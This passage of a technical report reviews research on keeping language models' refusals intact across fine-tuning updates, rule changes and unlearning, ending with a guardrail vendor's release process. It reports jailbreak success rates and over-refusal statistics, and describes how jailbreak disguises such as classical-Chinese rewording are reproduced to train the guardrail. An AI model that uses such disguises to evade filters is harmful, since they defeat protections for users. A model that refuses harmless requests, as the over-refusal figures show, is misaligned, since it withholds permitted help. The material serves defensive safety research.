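The high over-refusal under supervised replay may partly come from the choice of examples. The harmful requests in the buffer were plainly worded, while the harmless ones used the elaborate style of jailbreaks. A model could fit both by refusing plain requests that mention something dangerous, which describes the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard and XSTest. Including plainly worded harmless requests might have reduced over-refusal, but the study did not test this.

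It tested a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, using both loss terms on Mistral in two of the orders. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 points and attack success rose by 6 points. In the other, over-refusal fell by 15 points and attack success rose by 1 point. The proportions in the buffer are therefore worth adjusting before a team gives up on replay.

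None of this showed in the task scores. Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four versions, even though the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 1% to about 70%. A team that tests only whether the model learned the new task will miss both the loss of refusals and the side effects of restoring them.

Looking inside the model is also not a reliable way to check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction in a model's internal numbers largely controls refusal. This direction is the average of those numbers over harmful requests minus their average over harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the direction before and after training, with 1 meaning unchanged. On Mistral, it was 0.98 after distillation, 0.72 after supervised replay and 0.74 without replay. An alarm based on changes in the direction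 would have gone off equally for the last two versions, although the one trained with replay answered 1% of harmful requests and the one trained without it answered 70%.

The researchers repeated the four versions in one order with two more random seeds, and the contrast between supervised replay and distillation remained. It also appeared in a single-order test on Google's Gemma-2-9B. However, automatic judges produced all the attack success and refusal figures. The harmful requests were also fixed, so the results provide little evidence about someone who keeps rewriting a request until it works.

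### Other ways to protect refusals

Distillation looks much better in *Unforgotten Safety*, where it cut attack success after the maths task from 66.0% to 0.5%. Alssum and colleagues had first trained their model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless, and then distilled from that safer version. The two results are compatible because distillation copies the teacher model's behaviour, and the other study used a poor teacher. If a model already has serious faults, its developers should correct them before using it as the reference for later updates.

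Two other studies protect refusals without relying mainly on replay. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) restricts how a new task can change the model's weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the training examples that do the most damage. The table gives one main result from each study.

| Study | Method | Stored safety examples | Later tasks | Without protection | With protection | Measured over-refusal? |
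|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Distillation from a safety-trained model | 250 | 1 | 66.0% attack success | 0.5% | Yes |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Supervised replay and distillation (Mistral) | 500 | 3 | 68.7% attack success | 7.4% | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Restricted weight changes, with repairs | 500, plus 200 for monitoring | 3 | Safety score of 43.6 | 85.2 | No |
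| Bach and colleagues | Selection of training examples (Qwen2.5) | None | 4 | 36.7% attack success | 10.2% | No |

These results can't be ranked against each other because the models, tasks and harmful requests differ. Guo and colleagues' safety score, where higher is better, also combines refusals with truthfulness and bias. Supervised replay on Mistral would look almost perfect without the last column, which shows its over-refusal.

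Alssum and colleagues tested five other methods alongside distillation on stored examples. They also mixed harmful examples into the users' data, because a company that offers fine-tuning as a service doesn't control what its customers upload. With 10% harmful data, attack success after the maths task was 76.7% without protection and 2.3% with distillation. With 30%, distillation kept it to 4.8%. A version that stored no examples, and instead matched the old model's internal numbers on the new data, worked about as well at 10%. At 20%, attack success with this version rose to 55.6% because the new data contained too many harmful requests with harmful answers.

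A small store was enough in this setting, as reducing it from 250 examples to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. With distillation from stored examples, the model refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests on average, depending on the task, compared with about 1% without protection. Without the safety-trained model's refusal rate for comparison, it is unclear whether distillation added these refusals or preserved existing ones.

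### Restricting changes to the weights

SafeAnchor starts from the idea that only a few directions of change in the weights affect refusals strongly. It estimates these from 500 safety examples, using the Fisher information described earlier for elastic weight consolidation. About eight directions in each layer of the adapter accounted for 90% of the effect. During later training, the method removes the part of each step that lies along them:

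g′ = g − VVᵀg

Here g is the gradient for the new task, and the columns of V are the protected directions. For example, in a model with two weights, if g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), then only (0, 4) remains. The method relaxes this restriction in layers that matter less for safety, so the model can still learn the task.

Small losses can still accumulate, so Guo and colleagues also penalise changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. After each task, they test its refusals on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, they train the model briefly on a mixture of safety examples and the new task. They did this after 3 of the 15 training stages in their main experiment.

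They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, and later added finance and science.

| Training | Before | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

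SafeAnchor slowed the decline to about 2 points per task. If that rate continued, another five tasks would bring the score to about 72. Performance on the new tasks stayed within about 1.3 points of unrestricted training after three tasks, and the whole process took roughly 1.3 times as long.

The poor result from mixing in safety data is hard to reconcile with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's result, in which supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers with a buffer that made up 9% of the training data. The two studies used different safety data, and the combined score may have fallen because of truthfulness or bias instead of refusals. The starting score also seems high. An average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias. Bach and colleagues report truthfulness scores of about 38 to 43 for newer models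 after fine-tuning, though perhaps on another version of the test. A team would be wise to try ordinary replay on its own model before adopting the more complicated method.

The two studies also found different effects of task order. Without protection, the final score in Guo and colleagues' study was between 40.5 and 44.9 for all six orders of medicine, law and code, a much narrower range than Llama's above. Their tasks may have been more alike in the damage they did.

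### Leaving out damaging examples

Bach and colleagues address a different case, where whoever updates the model has no safety data. They measure the size of each training example's gradient, which indicates how strongly that example would change the weights. From each batch, they discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, then train only on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

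Three models were fine-tuned on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Attack success rates are averaged over the four stages.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

Training on less data does less damage in any case, so the comparison with a random fifth of the data is an important control. Using a random fifth accounts for almost half of the improvement on Llama but only about a fifth of it on Qwen2.5. Performance on the tasks was about the same as with all the data, or better. Calculating the gradients made training take 1.5 times as long.

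The examples with the largest gradients were harmless and had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for the selected examples. Many were classification or factual questions. A chatbot that usually writes full paragraphs has to change a lot to produce a one-word answer. Limiting the size of each training step helped much less, reducing attack success on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, so what the model learns from the examples seems to matter more than step size.

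Short answers cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, training on one-word sentiment labels did far less measured damage than training on maths solutions. The training order also made a large difference. On Llama, the selected examples led to an attack success rate of 18.3% in the main order but 1.0% and 0.8% in two others.

Elastic weight consolidation was unreliable in all three studies. It left attack success at 44.8% after Alssum and colleagues' maths task and at 40.2% on Bach and colleagues' Llama model. In the SafeAnchor experiment, it raised the final safety score only from 43.6 to 52.1. The method had also done poorly with classifiers. None of the studies in this comparison used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the much larger commercial models is unknown.

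### When the old refusals are wrong

These experiments test whether, after later training, a model still refuses the requests it was already supposed to refuse. The later tasks are harmless, and the labels on harmful requests don't change. The results are therefore useful to a team that wants to add a skill without losing a mitigation, but they don't show what happens when the team adds a new category of harm or changes a rule.

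After a rule change, the same protection can preserve outdated refusals, just as it can preserve outdated labels in a classifier. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) warns that changed preferences can invalidate stored examples. Suppose the bank's supplier decides that its chatbot may now explain how betting odds work but should still refuse to place bets. If the replay buffer contains old refusals to answer questions about odds, the supplier would have to replace them with approved answers.

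*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) cautions that relabelling old examples may not improve accuracy and can waste space in the buffer. Its method detects drift and updates the buffer to match. Neither work deals with language models' refusals, and detecting drift is less of a problem when someone has deliberately rewritten the rule. Even so, the buffer needs new examples of questions about odds as well as corrected old ones.

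Distillation is harder to correct because it trains the model to match the old model's scores. Deleting the questions about odds would stop training the model directly to refuse them. But distillation on Mistral preserved behaviour well beyond the stored requests, so the remaining gambling examples might still lead the model to refuse questions about odds. The supplier would need to train a new reference model under the revised rule, or at least add approved answers with enough weight to override the old scores.

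SafeAnchor could hinder the change in two ways. After every task, it combines its new protected directions with the earlier ones, so correcting the safety examples would not immediately remove directions learned from the old rule. Its monitoring could also count compliance with the new rule as damage. If the model originally refused 180 of the 200 test requests, repairs would begin when it refused fewer than 171. Answering ten of those 180 requests because the new rule permits them would therefore trigger training to refuse them again.

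Selecting examples by gradient stores no refusals, but it could still interfere with teaching the model a new rule. If the model would refuse a question about odds, an example that answers it is likely to have a large loss and gradient. The method would then discard many of the examples that teach the new rule. A team should exempt such examples from the selection or teach the new rule in a separate update.

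### Training a revised policy into the model

There is much less research on changing a model's trained policy than on preserving it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, points out that the usual methods assume a single round of training on fixed preferences and cannot incorporate later changes without repeating the whole process. The survey describes the goal as satisfying current preferences while staying close to behaviour that earlier training established. Staying close to earlier behaviour helps only where the earlier rules still apply.

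*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a solution. It trains a written policy into a model's weights without human-written sample answers. A strong language model first reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The model being updated then acts as both a teacher, which has the policy in its prompt, and a student, which sees only the request. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. After training, the model should follow the policy without having it in the prompt.

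This is distillation again, but the teacher has the new rules. The loss for each token is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two, one beginning an answer and one beginning a refusal. If the student gives the answer a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, D is 1.61. If the student's probability falls to 5%, D drops to 0.04. The loss is therefore largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a very low one.

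Many invented requests are useless for training because the model already refuses them. Wu and colleagues therefore select the requests for which the policy changes the answer most. They score each request by taking the student's average log probability per token for its own answer and subtracting its average for the teacher's answer. Averages of −0.5 and −3.0 would give a score of 2.5, and the request would probably stay in the training set. On one test, the model resisted 88% of jailbreaks after training on requests selected this way, compared with 74% after training on requests chosen at random.

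The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Attack success is the average of two tests with direct requests and two with jailbreaks.

| Method | Attack success | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Average on knowledge, science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
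| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

Surprisingly, the trained model did better than its first teacher, the original model with the policy in its prompt. This may be because the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's during training, so the teacher improves too. Training took only 50 steps of 128 examples. In law and finance, it also made answers less harmful while the model continued to answer nearly all harmless questions. This training could be a fast alternative to collecting expert-written refusals for a new restriction.

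However, every test added or strengthened restrictions. In principle, a team could relax a rule in the same way, by giving the teacher the revised policy and inventing requests that the revision newly permits, but only if the teacher followed the revised policy. Piao and colleagues tested an image model that often ignored permissive policies, and a teacher that did the same would train the student to keep refusing. Wu and colleagues leave successive versions of a policy and conflicts between policies to future work, so there is also no evidence on whether a second policy would erase the first.

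*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a model to stop refusing on one topic could also worsen its behaviour in other areas, and that including examples from those areas largely repaired the damage. For the betting-odds change, the supplier should therefore train on the approved answers along with examples of the model still refusing requests it should refuse, such as those to place bets or commit fraud. It should then test all three kinds of request, because a model that explains odds may also have become more willing to help with betting or fraud.

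## Choosing the order of updates

A team often has several updates waiting at once. For example, the supplier of the bank's chatbot might need to teach it to refuse requests for gambling help, improve its summaries of German documents and stop it from repeating customers' personal details. The order of these updates can matter for two reasons.

If the supplier trains the model on one dataset after another, each round can overwrite what earlier rounds taught, so the last round tends to have the most influence. This is why, when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on the same three harmless tasks in six different orders, it answered between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests, depending on the order.

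Order also matters when a team retrains from scratch on all its data at each update. This avoids forgetting, and the final version is trained on the same data in any order, but the versions released before it differ. A classifier trained on threats and fraud protects users from different harms than one trained on threats and gambling. Data on one harm can also help a system handle another, so the benefit of an update depends partly on the data the system already had.

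### Adding languages in two orders

*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) studied this second situation by comparing Goodtriever, which steers a model with stored passages, and DExperts, which steers it with two extra fine-tuned models. Both were applied to mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers added toxic and non-toxic comments in six languages, one language at a time, in two orders. After each addition, the model continued 600 translated sentences about people from various groups, and Google's Perspective scored the continuations.

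To measure how much a new language helped the others, they defined the cross-lingual mitigation effect (CLME):

CLME(i, j) = Σ [EMT(i−1, k) − EMT(i, k)], summed over every language k except j

Here j is the language added at step i, and EMT(i, k) is the expected maximum toxicity in language k after that step. Suppose a system covers English, French and Spanish, and adding French comments lowers EMT from 0.30 to 0.28 in English and from 0.36 to 0.31 in Spanish. The effect of adding French is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, not counting any improvement in French. A negative value means adding the language raised EMT overall across the other languages.

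| Step | First order | DExperts | Goodtriever | Second order | DExperts | Goodtriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | 0.28 | 0.09 | French | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Russian | 0.03 | 0.02 | Portuguese | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| 3 | Italian | 0.00 | 0.01 | English | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 4 | French | 0.02 | −0.02 | Italian | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Portuguese | 0.00 | 0.05 | Spanish | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Spanish | 0.01 | 0.03 | Russian | 0.13 | 0.07 |
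| Total | | 0.34 | 0.18 | | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With DExperts, the first language added helped most, as one might expect when there is more toxicity left to remove. With Goodtriever, however, English helped the other languages twice as much when it was added third as when it was added first.

The measure leaves out the language being added at each step, so the second order's higher totals mean only that more of the improvement in each language came from data in other languages, not that this order produced a less toxic model. Improvement from other languages' data could still matter to users, who might get some protection before anyone has collected comments in their own language.

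Toxicity in each language differed between the two orders by 0.03 on average with Goodtriever and by 0.10 with DExperts. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is more sensitive to order. But these figures are weak evidence about forgetting, because they retrained the DExperts models from scratch and rebuilt Goodtriever's search index at every step. By the sixth step, both orders had used the same six languages, so any remaining difference would have to come from chance or details of the training. The study also tried only two of the 720 possible orders.

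Changing which comments each language received made a bigger difference. DExperts reduced toxicity in Arabic, Hindi and Korean by 12% when every language had translations of the same comments, and by 43% when each language had translations of different comments. The number of comments per language was the same, but the system had many more distinct examples to learn from. Goodtriever did not benefit from different comments, and in the languages with more resources it did slightly better with the same ones (a 43% reduction against 38%). A team that extends a fine-tuned system with translated data should probably vary the comments before worrying about the order of the languages.

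### Safety training before or after other training

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two possible orders of sequential training in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on one capability task and then one safety task, and repeated the experiment in the reverse order. The capability tasks were science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), avoiding stereotypes when answering questions (BBQ), and responding well when someone objected to an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on the first task after training on the second, averaged over three runs.

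| Capability task | Safety task | Safety loss, safety first | Capability loss, capability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGen | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ARC | BBQ | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | ToxiGen | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | BBQ | 13.5 | 7.4 |
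| CommonsenseQA 2 | SaFeRDialogues | 4.4 | −1.0 |

In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more points when trained first than the capability task did when trained first. The safety tasks lost 17.9 points on average and the capability tasks lost 3.8, though three pairs account for 80% of the total safety loss. Putting safety last can still reduce capability, as training on BBQ lowered the model's CommonsenseQA score by 16.9 points.

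The large losses on BBQ may have occurred because questions in ARC and CommonsenseQA always have a definite answer, so training on them taught the model to pick one every time. In some BBQ questions, a short passage gives too little information, and the correct response is "can't answer". For example, a passage may mention a rich and a poor part of town and then ask which group uses drugs. In other questions, the passage contains the answer. If the two kinds are equally common in the test, as they were in the training data, a model that answers every clear question correctly but never chooses "can't answer" would score 50%. The model scored 54.6% after training on ARC and 51.2% after training on CommonsenseQA. This effect resembles how training on maths or code weakens refusals.

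Ung and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on curvature, which is how sharply the loss on the first task rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If training on the second task changes the weights by Δθ, the loss on the first rises by at most about

½ ρ |Δθ|²

where ρ is the greatest curvature in any direction. Moving the weights twice as far therefore quadruples this limit. ToxiGen and BBQ had much higher curvature than the capability tasks, and curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. With only six tasks, this is suggestive at best. Still, a team could train on each dataset separately, measure the curvature, and put the datasets with the highest values last. It could also lower the learning rate for the second task, which reduced forgetting in these experiments but may leave the new task poorly learned.

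A company cannot always do safety training last, because its customers may fine-tune the model afterwards. In that case, it helps to retrain the model briefly on some of the old safety data. Retraining on a random 5% of the safety examples, a little over 100, restored almost all of the lost accuracy and only slightly reduced performance on the capability task. The bank's supplier could do this after its update on German summaries.

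### Which groups lose most

An average loss can conceal a larger one for a particular group of people. For a safety task A and a group g, Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as

B(A, g) = F(A, g) − F(A)

where F(A) is the overall loss of accuracy on the task and F(A, g) is the loss on examples about that group. The largest value was 10.1 points, when CommonsenseQA 2 followed ToxiGen. Overall accuracy fell by 38.1 points in that case, so the worst-affected group lost about 48.

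The differences between groups look too consistent to be only chance. Statements about Muslims lost the most accuracy after all three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were always among the five worst affected. Some group will always lose more than the average, though, even if only by chance. ToxiGen's 4,455 test statements cover 13 groups, or about 340 statements per group, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

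The results on BBQ suggest that this ranking isn't fixed. Questions about age and disability were consistently among the worst affected, while those about religion were among the least. A team therefore can't rely on published lists of vulnerable groups and has to break down its own results by group.

### Unlearning depends on earlier training

Some updates remove content from a model, such as a customer's personal details or instructions for making a weapon. Unlearning trains a model to drop such content without retraining it from scratch. The usual goal is retrain equivalence, where the model behaves as if its developers had retrained it without the unwanted data.

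Yu, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a common family of methods, those that use only the data to be removed, cannot guarantee this. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the unwanted examples.

The proof concerns simple linear models that have trained on the same datasets in different orders. They end up with slightly different weights, and gradient ascent widens the gap. In the simplest case, with a single weight, the difference after t steps is

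Δₜ = (1 + m)ᵗ Δ₀

where Δ₀ is the difference at the start and m is a positive number that depends on the step size and the data. If m is 0.1, the difference grows 2.6-fold in 10 steps and 117-fold in 50. It grows because gradient ascent pushes hardest where the error is already large, so whichever model is further off moves away faster. Eventually the two models differ too much for both to match the same retrained model.

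The researchers then tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on general instructions, facts about fictional authors, maths problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order and tried the refusals in each of the four possible positions. They then made the models unlearn the refusals. Nobody would want to do this in practice, but it shows how the order of training affects unlearning.

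The damage to maths accuracy differed by more than 20 points between training orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the refusals were also hardest to remove when the model had learned them last.

A smaller experiment is more worrying for harm mitigation. Researchers trained a Llama model on two wordings of the unsafe answer to each of 40 harmful requests, along with a refusal, in all six possible orders. They then removed one wording. The other wording also became unlikely after two of the training orders, but not after the other four. If two teams used the same method to remove the same harmful answer, one might succeed while the other left a paraphrase in place, only because their models had learned the responses in different orders.

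The theorem does not cover methods that also train on data the model should keep, as many practical methods do. But those methods can still have problems when removal requests keep arriving.

### Successive removal requests

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that errors too small to matter after one removal can accumulate over several. For example, in *FIT to Forget* (2026), a single removal by gradient ascent had little effect on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but accuracy dropped quickly over a sequence of 25 removals, both on the removed content and on the content the model should have kept.

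Serious damage can appear much sooner. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, made four successive requests to remove news articles from a Llama 2 model. They used SimNPO, an established unlearning method, both alone and with their own addition, CLReg. CLReg pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted content away from that of the content it should keep. Higher scores are better in both halves of the table.

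| After request | Retained knowledge, SimNPO | Retained knowledge, with CLReg | Removal, SimNPO | Removal, with CLReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.807 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.410 | 1.000 | 0.604 |

With SimNPO alone, retained knowledge fell by 37.1% between the first request and the fourth. Adding CLReg limited the fall to 3.0%, but removal became steadily less effective. A score combining the two goals was similar for both versions at the end (0.460 and 0.489), so CLReg mostly exchanged loss of knowledge for weaker removal. The strength of CLReg also mattered a great deal. At 0.3 of the normal setting, retained knowledge was as good as with SimNPO alone after the first request but had collapsed to 0.061 by the fourth, which testing only one request would not have revealed.

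About two thirds of SimNPO's loss came with the fourth request. Perhaps the damage builds up over several requests until the model suddenly gets much worse, or perhaps the fourth set of articles was unusually close to the material the model should have kept. Running the same requests in another order would help to tell these explanations apart, but Tang and Khanna tested only one sequence.

Developers can avoid choosing an order by handling each removal request independently. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each request, starting from the same original model, and then merges all the adapters. With 50 requests, the original, reversed and random orders gave identical results. The test confirms that order doesn't matter, which the design guarantees, but it doesn't show that the removal worked well.

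*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and turns each request to remove content into written refusal rules. When a question resembles that content, the system retrieves the closest rules and a language model checks whether they apply. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.6% to 28.9%, close to guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%, compared with 61.9% for the best of five fine-tuning methods. In a separate test with 20 successive requests, refusal rates for earlier requests barely changed.

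Although the order of the rules doesn't matter, adding more of them can still increase unnecessary refusals. On a Llama model, the system refused between 1.3% and 3.0% of general-knowledge questions with the rules for a single hazardous subject, and 3.1% with the rules for all three. The hazardous knowledge also remains in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the rules can access it. The approach therefore suits a company that controls access to its model better than one that publishes the weights.

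### How to test an order

A team that has the resources should retrain on the pooled data. This removes the effect of training in sequence, so the team can release the most urgent protection first without worrying about how later updates will affect it. Before retraining, the team has to replace any examples that a rule change has made wrong, as with a replay buffer.

Otherwise, the team should try several orders. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) notes that finding the best order requires data from every task in advance. The team can have that data for a backlog of updates, but not when new harms arrive one by one. Trying several orders can still show which training method works best when the team doesn't control the order. A rule change must come after the rule it replaces, so the team should leave out any order that reverses them.

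The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three updates to 120 for five. A team with four updates, A to D, could start with ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each update in each position once. It should also train each order more than once, because chance differences between runs can look like effects of order. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this with models that predict where vehicles will go. They tested four training methods on four kinds of road, in all 24 orders, with three runs of each. Swapping the last two tasks in one order completely reversed the ranking of the methods, but the gap between the best two was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

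Order still had a large effect in that study, almost entirely because of which task came first. The smallest dataset had about a tenth as many records as the next smallest. When it came first, the average error on that task was 21.5 metres, compared with 3.3 metres or less in later positions. By the end of the sequence, the error was about 1 metre whatever the task's position. A team building a classifier from scratch should therefore avoid starting with a new harm that it has few examples of. This matters less for a system that already works.

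Testing only one order can also make the wrong method look better. In Bach and colleagues' tests on Llama, training on a random selection of examples had a final attack success rate of 7.8% in one order, against 15.5% for elastic weight consolidation. In another order, the rates were 15.5% and 12.8%, so elastic weight consolidation did better. Differences of this size also occur outside safety training. In *Task-Oriented Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning in Text Classification* (2026), reversing the order of the tasks raised average accuracy from 60.75% to 66.99%.

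A team should report a method's result for the worst order as well as its average across orders. Suppose one method's recall on its weakest harm is between 78% and 83% in six orders, with an average of 80.5%. Another method reaches 88% to 91% in five orders but only 62% in the sixth, for an average of 85%. The second method has the higher average, but the first is safer if the team can't choose the order. The report should also give the number of orders and runs, because the worst of 24 results will usually be lower than the worst of four. If the team does choose its best order, it should confirm the result on fresh examples, since the best of several results is partly due to luck.

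After the last update, even if it has nothing to do with safety, the team should test again for every earlier harm and report the results separately for each affected group. If an old protection has weakened, a short round of training on a small sample of the old data may restore it. That round is another update, so the team has to repeat the tests afterwards.

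## Testing and releasing an update, followed through one deployed system

Repeating the tests after every update helps only if the team has decided which results should stop a release. Ming and colleagues publish the release rule for Sangfor's guardrail and the guardrail's scores over six updates between April and June 2026, so readers can check how the rule worked in practice.

Sangfor put the starting version into production on 30 March 2026. It is a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English examples. The six updates covered, in order, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, help with gambling, harmful role-play, and requests disguised as mathematics.

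### From 30 examples to 4,000

An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. The description has to specify what counts as harmful and what doesn't. The gambling description covers coaching people to bet, helping them cheat and encouraging them to gamble, but not discussing gambling as a social problem.

Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. Sangfor uses several models to make the examples more varied, and because a single model refuses too many requests to write harmful text.

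To reproduce a jailbreak technique, the system works out rules for disguising a request and applies them to plain requests that staff have already labelled. If the technique uses classical Chinese, for example, one rule changes the style and another replaces sensitive words with metaphors. The system disguises harmless requests in the same way, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking everything in classical Chinese.

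For a new category, the models write texts that imitate the confirmed examples, and every harmless text resembles a harmful one on the same subject. One harmful text about a gas leak tells people to switch on an extractor fan, which can ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. The two texts have much the same tone and vocabulary, so the guardrail has to judge the advice itself.

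The system then automatically tests each label with instructions based on the staff's description, because a general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to get the same answer for a betting guide and a warning against gambling. For a jailbreak technique, it also checks that the examples cover all ten of Sangfor's broad harm categories and that 20–30% of the harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones. Anything that fails these checks goes back for repair.

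### Keeping what the current guardrail gets wrong

The guardrail then in production judges each remaining example eight times, with some randomness. An example is "hard" if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard example and a limited number of easy ones. For each label, with H hard and E easy examples, it keeps

H + min(ρH, E)

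where ρ is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other. In the gambling update, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Adding 380 and 280 easy examples gives 1,900 harmful and 840 harmless, or 2,740 in all. Ming and colleagues call this step rebalancing, but the result is less balanced than the original 4,000 examples.

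They compared this selection with three alternatives on two threats. The starting guardrail missed most of the gambling requests for one threat and blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play for the other.

| Examples used | Gambling: number | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Role-play: number | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting guardrail) | – | 42.6 | 17.8 | 52.4 | – | 97.4 | 66.9 | 84.1 |
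| All | 4,000 | 96.9 | 2.0 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 97.6 | 1.4 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 89.9 | 8.8 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 | 3.1 | 93.6 |
| Hard, with more easy ones from the weaker label | 2,980 | 96.6 | 8.0 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 95.3 | 1.4 | 97.3 |
| Hard, with more easy ones from the stronger label (Sangfor's choice) | 2,740 | 98.9 | 1.5 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 98.4 |

The paper reports an F1 of 89.37 on role-play when only hard examples are used, but this is identical to its recall figure and looks like a copying error. This report instead uses about 93.6, calculated from the published error rates and the size of the test set. Leaving out the easy examples therefore lowered F1 by about 5 points on role-play, not the 9 that the paper reports, and by 8.5 points on gambling.

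The loss probably occurs because "easy" means easy for the current guardrail, whereas Sangfor trains each new version from the original Qwen model. That model hasn't learned the easy cases, so it needs some examples of them.

There is less evidence that selecting examples is better than using all of them. On gambling, Sangfor's selection scored 1.3 points higher than the full set, a difference of nine of the 756 test conversations, and on role-play the two scored the same. Selection saves 1,200 to 2,000 examples per update. Ming and colleagues argue that this saving grows as updates accumulate, but each update saves at most about 1% of the 200,000 examples the guardrail started with. A team without the time to build the selection step could probably use all the examples.

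### Applying the release rule

After training on all the data retained so far, the system tests the new version and applies the following rule:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new data and trains again.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and F1 on every earlier threat is no more than 5 points below the previous version's, the new version is ready for release.
- In all other cases, it runs a corrective stage and tests again.

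The corrective stage trains the model by reinforcement learning on all the data so far, rewarding correct verdicts, as in RSafe. It penalises missed harm more than false alarms and gives extra weight to examples the model still often gets wrong. If the model fails twice on a threat, the security staff take over.

The table shows the rule applied to the published scores. The last column gives the largest loss on any earlier threat compared with the previous version.

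| Update | Threat | F1 before | F1 after training | F1 after correction | Largest loss on an earlier threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 92.65 | 96.65 | – |
| 2 | False territorial claims | 24.62 | 98.98 | – | 0.54 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | – | 0.55 |
| 4 | Gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | – | 0.33 |
| 5 | Role-play | 87.33 | 93.46 | 98.44 | 0.40 |
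| 6 | Mathematical disguise | 68.67 | 97.00 | – | 0.83 |

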